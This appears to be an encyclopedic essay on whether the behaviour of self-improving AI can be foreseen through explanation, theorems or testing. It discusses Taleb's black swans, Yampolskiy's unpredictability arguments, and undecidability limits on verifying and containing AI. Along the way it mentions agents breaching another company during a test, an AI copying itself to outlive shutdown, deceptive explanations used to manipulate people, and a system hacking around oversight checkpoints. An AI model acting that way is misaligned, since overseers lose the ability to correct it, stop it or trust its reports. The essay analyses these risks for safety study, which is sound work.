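# Unforeseen behaviour from self-improving AI, and whether explaining AI systems can prevent the harm

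## What black swans, self-improving AI and explanation methods are

A black swan is an event that its observers did not expect, that has extreme effects, and that seems explainable only afterwards. The idea developed in the study of financial risk. Some AI researchers now apply it to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with less and less human work. They expect such systems to do harmful things that nobody anticipated. Others reply that people can forecast the harm through measurement, or that they can foresee it by explaining how the systems work. Still others think explanation is worthwhile only alongside guidelines and laws.

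Part of the dispute is about words. Someone who calls a danger "unforeseeable" may mean that nobody has thought of it, or only that nobody can quantify it, and these two problems have different remedies.

### Taleb's black swans

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering, gave the term "black swan" its present meaning. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, he sets three conditions. The event must lie outside regular expectations, "because nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It must have an extreme impact, and people must afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The outbreak of war in 1914 meets these conditions. Black swans can also be welcome events, such as the spread of the internet. The discovery of actual black swans in Australia surprised Europeans, who had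 only ever seen white ones, but it doesn't qualify because it had little impact.

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), each day strengthens the statistical case that humans care about the turkey's welfare, and what happens on day 1,001 surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Taleb makes the same point in the prologue about the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake that readers make with his idea. Calling an event a black swan is therefore incomplete without saying for whom. AI behaviour that a company's engineers had already seen in testing may still astonish the public.

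The turkey could have made slightly better use of its data. After n days without a slaughter, the usual 95% upper bound on the daily chance of one is about 3/n, which is 0.3% after 1,000 days. A daily risk that high compounds to roughly a two-in-three chance of slaughter within a year, so the turkey still had reason to worry. But the bound holds only if future days resemble past ones, and they didn't, because the farmer planned to slaughter the turkey on a particular date.

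Taleb argues more generally that the rarer an event is, the longer the record needed to estimate its frequency. An event that happens once in 1,000 days needs perhaps 3,000 days of records, and one that happens once in 5,000 days needs 15,000 or more. Even records this long give imprecise estimates. If an event has probability p per day and the record covers n days, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), which is 58% when three occurrences are expected. Where a single case can outweigh all the others together, as one billionaire's wealth can in a sample of a thousand people, the frequency of these rare cases matters most, and its estimate has an error of this size. Taleb adds that many different probability distributions fit the same past observations but imply different probabilities for everything beyond them.

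### Grey swans, and risk against uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one in three, which is a risk. Drawing yellow is uncertain because its chance could be anywhere from zero to two in three. A black swan would be drawing something that no player had thought the urn could contain.

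A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event of a kind already known to be possible but thought unlikely. It falls between events that can be measured and those nobody has imagined. Taleb gives earthquakes, stock market crashes and blockbuster books as examples in the *Glossary* to his book, and says people can take them somewhat into account but cannot calculate them precisely. The economists Barth and Schreft build a fuller scheme on Knight's distinction in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (2025).

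| Class | What people know beforehand | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White swan | The event and, roughly, its probability | The 2009 H1N1 pandemic, the Fukushima nuclear disaster |
| Grey swan | That the event is possible, but not how likely | The 1987 stock market crash, Chernobyl |
| Black swan | Neither; their model of the world has no place for the event | The first pandemic, the first financial crisis |

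Barth and Schreft reject Taleb's view that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. They point out that rarity can only describe an event that people already expect to happen now and then. If policymakers treat a black swan as a "100-year storm", they will spend their effort on better prediction, which is no use against something they have not conceived of. That is a good reason to separate black swans from rare but expected events, but it does not make the distinction objective. Their test is whether an event overturns the "common wisdom", which varies between communities and over time. For example, Barth and Schreft class COVID-19 as a black swan, other writers called it grey, and Taleb called it white, because a global pandemic was certain to come sooner or later.

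An AI event is no longer a black swan to people who know of a published warning about it. Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, criticised a bank's quarterly chart of "Black Swan" risks because an event no longer qualifies once somebody has acknowledged the possibility. In 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, described an AI system that runs copies of its own code on other machines, so that the copies keep running after somebody shuts down the original. If that happens and does great damage, it will be a grey swan to anyone who knew the literature and a black swan to most other people.

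How to respond to a danger therefore depends on whether it is a black swan or a grey one. Taleb told the United States Congress in written testimony, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, that nobody can measure black swan risks in any "quantitative and predictive manner", and that only a more robust system helps. A researcher who proposes to estimate how often an AI model will do something terrible is assuming that the behaviour is a grey swan.

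### Four things that can go unpredicted

The "it" in "nobody saw it coming" is also ambiguous. With AI, it could refer to at least four things, and a forecaster can be right about one of them and badly wrong about another.

People argue most about the pace of progress. Everitt and colleagues collected three surveys on when AI will reach or exceed human level. In 2009, a group of 21 conference attendees gave a median of 2045. A survey of 550 people found medians between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group. In the third, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would do every task better than human workers, and the result was 2061. Individual answers ranged from a few years away to never. Someone who misjudges the date by decades can still correctly describe what arrives.

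A new ability is something a system can do that its predecessors could not. People often decide in hindsight when an ability appeared. Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, told the news site Cybernews for *AI builds its own successors* that in November 2025 Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code became as good as an average programmer at most tasks. Somebody could have forecast that ability from a trend line without knowing what people, or the tool itself, would do with it.

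The unforeseen behaviour can also be a particular action, meaning what a system does on one occasion. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An evaluator who sets such a test expects some skill at breaking into computers, but not a break-in at another company. Everitt and colleagues had warned in general terms that understanding and predicting a very capable system's behaviour might be hard even with its blueprint in hand.

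The effects on the world come last, and they depend on much besides the AI system. For example, economists understood bank runs well by 2023, but Barth and Schreft note that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed that online banking and uninsured deposits had changed how runs unfold. The AI counterpart that worries Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, is a leak of model weights, the files that contain a trained system. He told Cybernews that if agents released the weights publicly, people could simply download and run the system. The effects of the release would then depend on what those people did with it.

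Taleb's condition of extreme impact applies only to effects, while the surprise can occur at any of the four points. A claim that AI behaviour is unpredictable "in principle" is usually about particular actions, and evidence about the pace of progress neither supports nor refutes it.

### From the intelligence explosion to automated research

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, which he called an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea in the 2000s and 2010s.

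Everitt and colleagues explain that a system that pursues goals has a reason to improve itself, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a more capable system. The improved version is better at finding further improvements, and if the pace of improvement keeps rising, an explosion in capability follows. Whether this happens depends on how large each round of improvement is relative to the last. Suppose that each round makes possible a next round r times as large. With r below 1, the rounds shrink and the total gain levels off at 1/(1 − r) times the first round, which is twice the first round for r = 0.5. With r at 1 or above, the process sustains itself.

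The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections Everitt and colleagues summarise, argued that an explosion is far from inevitable. Returns may diminish, so that r falls as the easy improvements run out. There may be physical limits to intelligence. Speed alone may not help, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still lose to a decent human at chess. Everitt and colleagues found these arguments "far from conclusive" and cited replies, including that AI systems could differ from humans in the quality of their thinking as well as its speed.

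Good's machine rewrites itself. In a different route, which the researcher Eric Drexler described to Everitt and colleagues, AI tools do more and more of AI research and development. Eventually the whole process becomes superhuman, although no single part of it is an agent with plans of its own. Work at AI companies today looks more like Drexler's version, because models write code, run experiments and suggest next steps while people decide what to build.

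Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. In *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an explainer carried by Fortune, the Associated Press reported that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. The looser definition includes work that began long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the stricter definition, under which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet".

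It is more useful to distinguish AI that assists research from AI that chooses and judges it. An assistant carries out an experiment that a person picked. AI that chooses and judges research decides which problem should get the next month's computing power and whether the result is good enough to build on. As long as people make those two decisions, someone can stop the process at each cycle of self-improvement.

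### How far the process has gone

Most of the numbers come from the companies themselves. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's essay says that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the share as over 90% in its headline about the same essay, so these figures are not reported consistently.

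Code is an input to research, and it can pile up behind a slower step. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much such a step limits the overall gain. If review used to take a fifth of a project's time and stays as slow as before, making everything else eight times as fast makes the whole project only 3.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding could not push the gain past five. Companies can escape this limit by reviewing less, but they then lose human judgement as well. Cao warned in Cybernews that engineers who cannot check the agents' work in time become "rubber stamps".

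Anthropic's figures on research are more relevant to the question. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development. Fortune reports that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", under human supervision. Claude therefore does more than assist, but it doesn't choose the tasks, since a person still writes the prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind the figure.

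One comparison suggests that AI models are getting better at research judgement. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic tested whether a model could pick a better next step in research sessions than the human researcher had picked. The best model did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to the same report, Anthropic named research taste, the sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end, as the remaining human advantage. Choosing the next step in a session is a smaller judgement than choosing the session's goal, but a rise of 13 points in five months is a reason not to assume that advantage is permanent.

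Fortune reports that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built a "research intern", its term for an automated system that does well-defined research tasks. Such a system counts as assisting researchers, because defining a task well is much of what a senior researcher does.

Anthropic published its essay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who saw some marketing in the essay along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Surveys of staff are weaker evidence than counts of code. According to gentic.news, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026 was that the model Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expressed doubts about this type of evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which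 assessed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, because its earlier research had shown that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The review covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and not Mythos Preview.

METR's other criticism, which points in the opposite direction, was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before fully automating it. The pace of research could therefore change a great deal without meeting the strict definition. The published shares of code and research measure how much of the work Claude does, not r. A company could hand over nine tenths of its research to AI while each round of improvement was smaller than the last.

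Anthropic describes three possible futures, which The Decoder summarises. First, the trend may stall because energy or chips run short or because progress levels off, though the company thinks this unlikely. Second, efficiency may keep growing while humans set the direction, which is where Anthropic places itself. Third, AI may come to build its own successors. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on this last case, in which each new version of Claude could be built by the one before it, "without human involvement".

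### Explanation methods, and what an explanation is for

Explanation-based methods try to make AI safer by giving reasons for a system's behaviour. There are three main families. Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, such as which words in a loan application made a model more likely to reject it. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The third family examines the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons step by step before it answers or acts. All three depend on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually caused the behaviour.

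A faithful explanation may still fail to predict what happens next. Taleb's third condition for a black swan is that people find many explanations afterwards, which make the event look predictable. Some of these explanations may even be true. In his prologue, Taleb writes that the French had been excellent students of history after the First World War, but they built a wall along the route of the last German invasion and Hitler went around it. Similarly, an explanation of why an AI model misbehaved last month can help predict future misbehaviour only if it also identifies the conditions under which the model will misbehave again, including conditions that nobody has tried.

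People can also predict things they cannot explain. According to Taleb's *Glossary*, it is easier to predict how an ice cube will melt into a puddle than to work out the cube's shape from the puddle. Similarly, a researcher can correctly predict a model's test scores by extending a trend, without knowing what inside the model produces them.

Prevention is different because it requires someone to act. A warning of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would not have stopped the wave, but it would have emptied the beaches. Some protection needs no forecast. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators raised the capital that banks must hold. Barth and Schreft credit such rules, which work whatever the source of the stress, with reducing the damage when COVID-19 struck, though governments still had to intervene.

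For AI agents, the hard part of prevention may be acting in time. Cao proposes judging human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how severe it is. An explanation that comes after an agent has acted is too late to stop that action, though it can help to repair the next model.

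## The case that the behaviour of smarter systems cannot be foreseen

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can never foresee in detail what a system smarter than themselves will do. If he is right, testing and explanation can make surprises from self-improving AI rarer but cannot eliminate them. Other researchers reach a similar conclusion from theorems about the limits of computation. Critics mostly accept the theorems but dispute how much follows from them.

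### Why a smarter agent must sometimes surprise people

Yampolskiy's claim concerns particular actions. A system is unpredictable in his sense if people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions it will take to reach its objectives, even when they know its final goals. He argues that any superintelligence has this property, by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
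2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict all its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever the superintelligence would do.
4. Anyone who makes the same decisions is just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

The proof shows that nobody can predict every decision a smarter system makes, but somebody may still predict nearly all of them. A club chess player foresees many of a grandmaster's moves, such as the recapture of a queen, and loses because of the few he misses. The proof does not show how many surprises there will be or whether any of them will matter for safety.

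Being able to predict a system's decisions also does not make someone as smart as the system. If the system is deterministic, an engineer could run a second copy on the same input and learn each decision in advance without becoming any smarter. But this works only for situations she can reproduce, and an agent acting in the world will encounter others.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still beat chance. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the agent and whoever is predicting it. He offers no measurements to support this rule, and one of his own sources gives a reason to doubt it. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, points out that a system less capable than humans overall may still surprise them if it looks for strategies where they don't. Surprising behaviour from today's models therefore doesn't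 show that they are smarter than their developers.

### Vinge's wall and the reply from chess

The idea goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a 1993 essay, which Yampolskiy quotes, Vinge wrote that authors who tried to extrapolate technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Novelists know this difficulty, because they can easily call a character brilliant but have to think of the character's brilliant plan before they can write it.

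Chess suggests that people can foresee the outcome of a system's behaviour even when they cannot foresee its exact actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make each turn, but they knew it would try to win. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty", in which an observer grows less confident about a capable agent's exact actions and more confident about where they will lead.

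A chess player can be almost certain of losing to a much stronger opponent but have almost no chance of predicting the opponent's full sequence of moves. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. For a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. Suppose the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves with 90% accuracy, which is generous. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then 0.9^40, or about 1.5%.

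This reply depends on knowing the agent's goal. A grandmaster who wants to let a child win will use the same skill to lose, and someone who knew only the two ratings would predict the wrong winner. In a tournament, the rules and the prize money make the goal obvious. Yampolskiy notes that people may know an AI system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Developers choose how to train a system, but they cannot easily determine what it has learned to pursue.

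Chess also limits how a system can pursue its goal: Deep Blue could only move pieces on 64 squares. An AI agent with internet access has far more options, so someone can correctly predict that it will complete its task and still know little about what it will do along the way. The people who ran the 2026 cybersecurity test knew what task they had set, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face.

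Some critics of Vinge think goals are easier to know than this suggests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that people will create the first superintelligence and so can influence its values. He suggested listing the few sets of values that its most influential creators are likely to hold, and predicting that the world will settle into a state that one of these sets favours. He also expected competing agents to behave in ways that economic theory can partly predict. But his forecast depends on the creators giving the system the values they intend, which is the problem that AI safety researchers are trying to solve. The physicist Michael Nielsen replied more modestly that people can exclude some futures because the laws of physics forbid them.

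An observer can infer something from a system's design without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, an engineer who found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. In related work, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, studied processes whose details nobody can predict faster than by running them, and found that some become predictable when described more coarsely. So a system that is unpredictable in detail may still be predictable at a coarser level.

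Prediction is hardest in what Arbital calls strong cognitive uncontainability, where an agent wins by using facts that people don't have, so they would not recognise that its strategy would win even if they saw it in advance. Deep Blue's moves were not like this, because they were all on the list of legal moves. In Barth and Schreft's scheme, a surprising but legal chess move is a grey swan, while an uncontainable strategy is a black swan. Arbital argues from history that such strategies exist, since people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although they had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth.

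In recursive self-improvement, this difficulty arises whenever someone has to approve a new system. "Vinge's Principle", another term from Arbital, is that an agent designing a smarter successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, whether the agent is a human engineer or an AI system building its own next version. Yudkowsky and his co-author Herreshoff concluded that the designer should inspect the design and predict the consequences of running it, rather than individual actions. This approach only helps if someone can understand the design.

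### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about advanced AI systems. Unexplainability means that for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. The claims are nearly the same, but he bases the first on the size of the systems and the second on the limits of human minds.

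His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. The system may instead give only the one or two most important facts, which is easy to follow but leaves out the other facts that affected the decision.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose the network adds up points and approves any application with a total above zero. An applicant's income contributes +3 and her savings +2, while the other 98 facts contribute an average of −0.06 each. The total is 5 − 5.88 = −0.88, so the network rejects her. Income and savings are the two largest contributions, yet someone who knew only those two would have predicted approval.

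The trade-off becomes extreme in large models. A person who read one parameter per second would need about 31,700 years to read a model with a trillion parameters. In an eight-hour day, they would read 28,800, or about one in 35 million. Any account that a safety team can use must therefore leave almost everything out.

But leaving out details is not always a fault. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet an engineer who knows only its temperature and pressure can predict whether a tank will burst. Yampolskiy himself says in *Unpredictability of AI* that people can usually predict common physical processes without following individual atoms. Omitted details matter if they could change the answer to the question at hand, as they did in the mortgage example but do not in the tank. Finding out which of these cases an AI model resembles requires experiments on real explanations,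 because an argument from size alone cannot settle it.

Yampolskiy also gives a more formal argument, which treats explanation as a kind of data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. However, this count covers all possible strings, most of which are random noise, whereas trained networks are not random because they learn from data full of regularities. The argument therefore shows that some conceivable decisions have no short explanation, but not that any actual system makes such decisions.

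Yampolskiy considers one possible solution, which is for the AI to make only decisions it can explain. He objects that it would sometimes reject the best decision, and that doing so might be unsafe. This is a real drawback, but hospitals and courts accept it when they insist on reasons even when an unexplained hunch might do better on average.

The argument from human limits uses the example of a chess computer that sacrifices its queen. The ideal explanation of this move would be a proof that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies after each of the first 11 moves, the full proof has 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, so no player can hold that many lines in mind. Yampolskiy compares adults facing a superintelligence to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and gets an answer that is simple enough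 to understand but leaves out most of the biology.

Strong chess players still understand queen sacrifices, because they group the possible lines of play under ideas such as "the king cannot escape from the corner". Mathematicians similarly break long proofs into lemmas to make them easier to understand. Yampolskiy's limit therefore applies to understanding every detail, while a safety team may need only an idea that covers all the cases that matter.

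He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. This correspondence is the weakest part of his case, and he admits that it might not preserve the meaning of either. A program reaches every decision through a finite series of steps, and a record of these steps is a complete explanation. Unlike the proofs that Gödel showed to be missing, this record always exists, though it can be too long for anyone to follow.

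His point about deception is more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations. A system that cannot give an explanation both true and understandable can still give a false but convincing one, and could tailor it to the listener. People who grow used to accepting such answers would then be unable to tell when the system begins to manipulate them.

Yampolskiy accepts that a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, is both explainable and comprehensible. He describes a spectrum between such programs and a superintelligence in unrestricted domains, but his argument does not establish where today's models fall on it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, nevertheless cites his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

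### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Perhaps another program could check a system that people cannot understand, but the theory of computation limits this approach too. Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever. Nobody knows whether a program will finish if it stops only when it finds an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

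Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, adapt his reasoning to AI safety. Suppose a perfect verifier could read the code of any AI model and report whether the model always behaves well. An adversary could then write a model that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "behaves well", and behaves well if the verdict is "misbehaves". The verifier would be wrong about this model either way, so a perfect verifier cannot exist.

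*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result about harm. Suppose a test could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. The new program does harm if T finishes and does none otherwise, so the test would reveal whether T finishes. Turing showed that no test can determine this for every program, which is known as the halting problem, so there is no perfect test for harm.

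Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, generalises the result. It shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check. But safety depends on what the program does.

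These are theorems, so no advance in AI will overturn them. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agreed with Toby Walsh that undecidable problems stay undecidable however intelligent the machine, though he denied that this prevents superintelligence. Even a highly intelligent AI supervisor would therefore be no more able than people to build the perfect test.

### What the theorems leave open

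The theorems rule out a single test that works for all programs, but a proof about one particular program may still be possible, as the physicist Matthew Fox points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). For example, anyone can verify that a short program prints "hello" and stops, even though no general method does this for every program.

Particular cases of a problem can sometimes be solved even when no general method exists, as one of the examples that Alfonseca and colleagues chose shows. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases with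 methods suited to each and proved that this machine was the five-state busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable, and the result is only partly reassuring because it took decades to settle machines with just five states.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also uses a demanding definition of a control strategy, which must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious checker can approve only programs it can prove safe and reject all the rest, including many harmless ones. Turing's and Rice's results do not rule this out. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a specification, works this way, and engineers have used it for safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling.

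Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change must run unrestricted programs and take in the state of the world. This objection is about usefulness rather than computability. A company that restricts its system gives up some of what the system could do, and its competitors may not restrict theirs.

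Fox disputes the conclusion on different grounds. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend entirely on a program's output, and he thinks containment depends on more than that. A program could write a secret into its memory, where anyone watching would see it, then erase it before giving an innocent answer. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in this way, so he concludes that Rice's theorem does not show that testing for containment is impossible. He concedes that it does show this if containment means only that the outputs are harmless. He also suspects that containment is undecidable even under his own definition, partly because of five experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a text chat, persuaded three human gatekeepers to let him out.

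Melo and colleagues propose making AI systems safe through how they are built. No method can verify an arbitrary AI system, but developers could start from parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also require that the system always halt. A standard neural network meets this requirement on each run, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. For a message of 100 characters at eight bits each, that is more than 10^240 inputs, too many for any computer to check.

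Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, in which a judging program examines every output and replaces each unacceptable one with a harmless default. This is provably safe by the judge's standard, but somebody still has to write down that standard. When the output is itself a computer program, as it often is when AI does research, the judge must determine what that program would do, which is the same undecidable question. The judge could reject any program that it cannot prove safe, but it would then reject a lot of useful code.

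The problem is worse for agents. A language model that produces one answer always stops, but an agent runs the model in a loop that is not guaranteed to end. Approving each output is also not the same as approving the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the total number of steps, for example to 2^80, and keeping the possible final states few enough, around 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

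### Systems that rewrite themselves

Certifying that one AI system is safe does not show that its successor will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita makes this objection to the proposal by Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint of June 2026. He agrees that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst cases the search would take impossibly long, as it would for the roughly 10^44 positions in chess. But a self-modifying system may turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and he uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to show that no algorithm can certify them all.

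In his result on self-improvement, he treats each round as an update rule that takes one program and returns the next. He shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine before an update whether it will leave the program's safety unchanged, because "still safe after the update" is another property that Rice's theorem covers. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

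The theorem applies only to update rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't cover a rule that accepts a change only with a proof that the new program is still safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods and regards them as sacrifices, since each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. The theorem also assumes that the successor depends only on what the current program does, not on how it is built. Real training changes a model's internal weights, so two models that behave identically can have different successors. The theorem doesn't cover such systems, though a similar one may well hold for them.

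Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding supervisors doesn't help. A supervisor able to audit everything a general AI system might do must itself be a general AI system, so it needs a supervisor of its own. His overall argument means that nobody can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe, but he writes that it does not imply they are in fact unsafe. A company could still recheck its system after every update, but the new version would either have to wait for the check to finish or act without a certificate in the meantime.

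### From unpredictable to dangerous

Many safe things are unpredictable in detail, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards or what a friend will say next. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet billions of people use phones without worry. They add that this practical confidence may not extend to a superintelligence. That may be true, but it does not follow from the undecidability of harm, which applies to phones as well.

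The argument also needs the premise that some of the unforeseen actions will be catastrophic. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy says that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. Even if so, the proportion of unsafe paths doesn't show which path a system will take. Most drivers cross a city without a collision, although most of the possible ways to drive across it involve one. Whether an AI system would also take a safe path depends on what it is trying to do and what it tries to avoid.

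The stronger reasons for expecting catastrophe are themselves predictions. Yampolskiy holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, whatever their final ones. Acquiring resources is the usual example, because resources help with almost any aim. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who fear human extinction consider it impossible to say precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, but they forecast that humans would not survive it. Similarly, a weaker chess player can expect to lose without being able to predict the stronger player's moves. The position is consistent, but it is alarming because it claims to know roughly what goals the system would pursue. Unpredictability adds only that people wouldn't foresee the decisive move.

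The harm from an unforeseen action also depends on whether people can recover from it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy likened permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance. LeCun expected countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past, with personal AI assistants screening out manipulation much as a spam filter screens out spam. According to Koçak and colleagues, both agree on the present state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether failures will be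 recoverable, and no theorem about computation is relevant to either question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related argument that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can still intervene. Even after a superintelligence exists, people might refuse it access to weapons, keep it dependent on humans for resources or shut it down. But a capable system might get around these later checkpoints, for instance by using hacking to gain access to weapons. Earlier checkpoints are more dependable, but people have to use them when the danger is still only predicted.

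Yampolskiy's standard has become stricter. In 2019 he concluded that completely safe AI is impossible but that people "can still strive for Safer AI". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, adds that safer AI is not enough where humanity's existence is at stake, since "there is no such thing as partial safety" in such cases. That paper concentrates on the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, and leaves average cases for later work. If developers could control the worst case, they could control the easier ones too, but failure in the worst case would not show whether the easier ones can be controlled. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that declaring safe AI impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever devise, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy answers that he is offering rigorous arguments and, where possible, proofs. However,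 the proofs concern perfect prediction and verification, and the claim that anything less is inadequate is a judgement about risk.

That judgement depends on how likely each unforeseen action is to cause a catastrophe, which none of the proofs establishes. Suppose a system takes n unforeseen actions, each with an independent probability q of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a billion such actions, it is about 63% if q is one in a billion, and about 0.1% if q is one in a trillion. The system is equally unpredictable in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an estimate of q.

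## The case that rare behaviour can be forecast by measurement

No theorem gives the probability that an unforeseen action will be catastrophic, but people can try to estimate it by testing. The simplest method is to run a system many times and count the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, which start to matter when a system has many users. Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test, and these forecast some kinds of harm fairly accurately.

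### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, by the same 3/n bound that applied to Taleb's turkey. At that rate, a billion uses would cause 300,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

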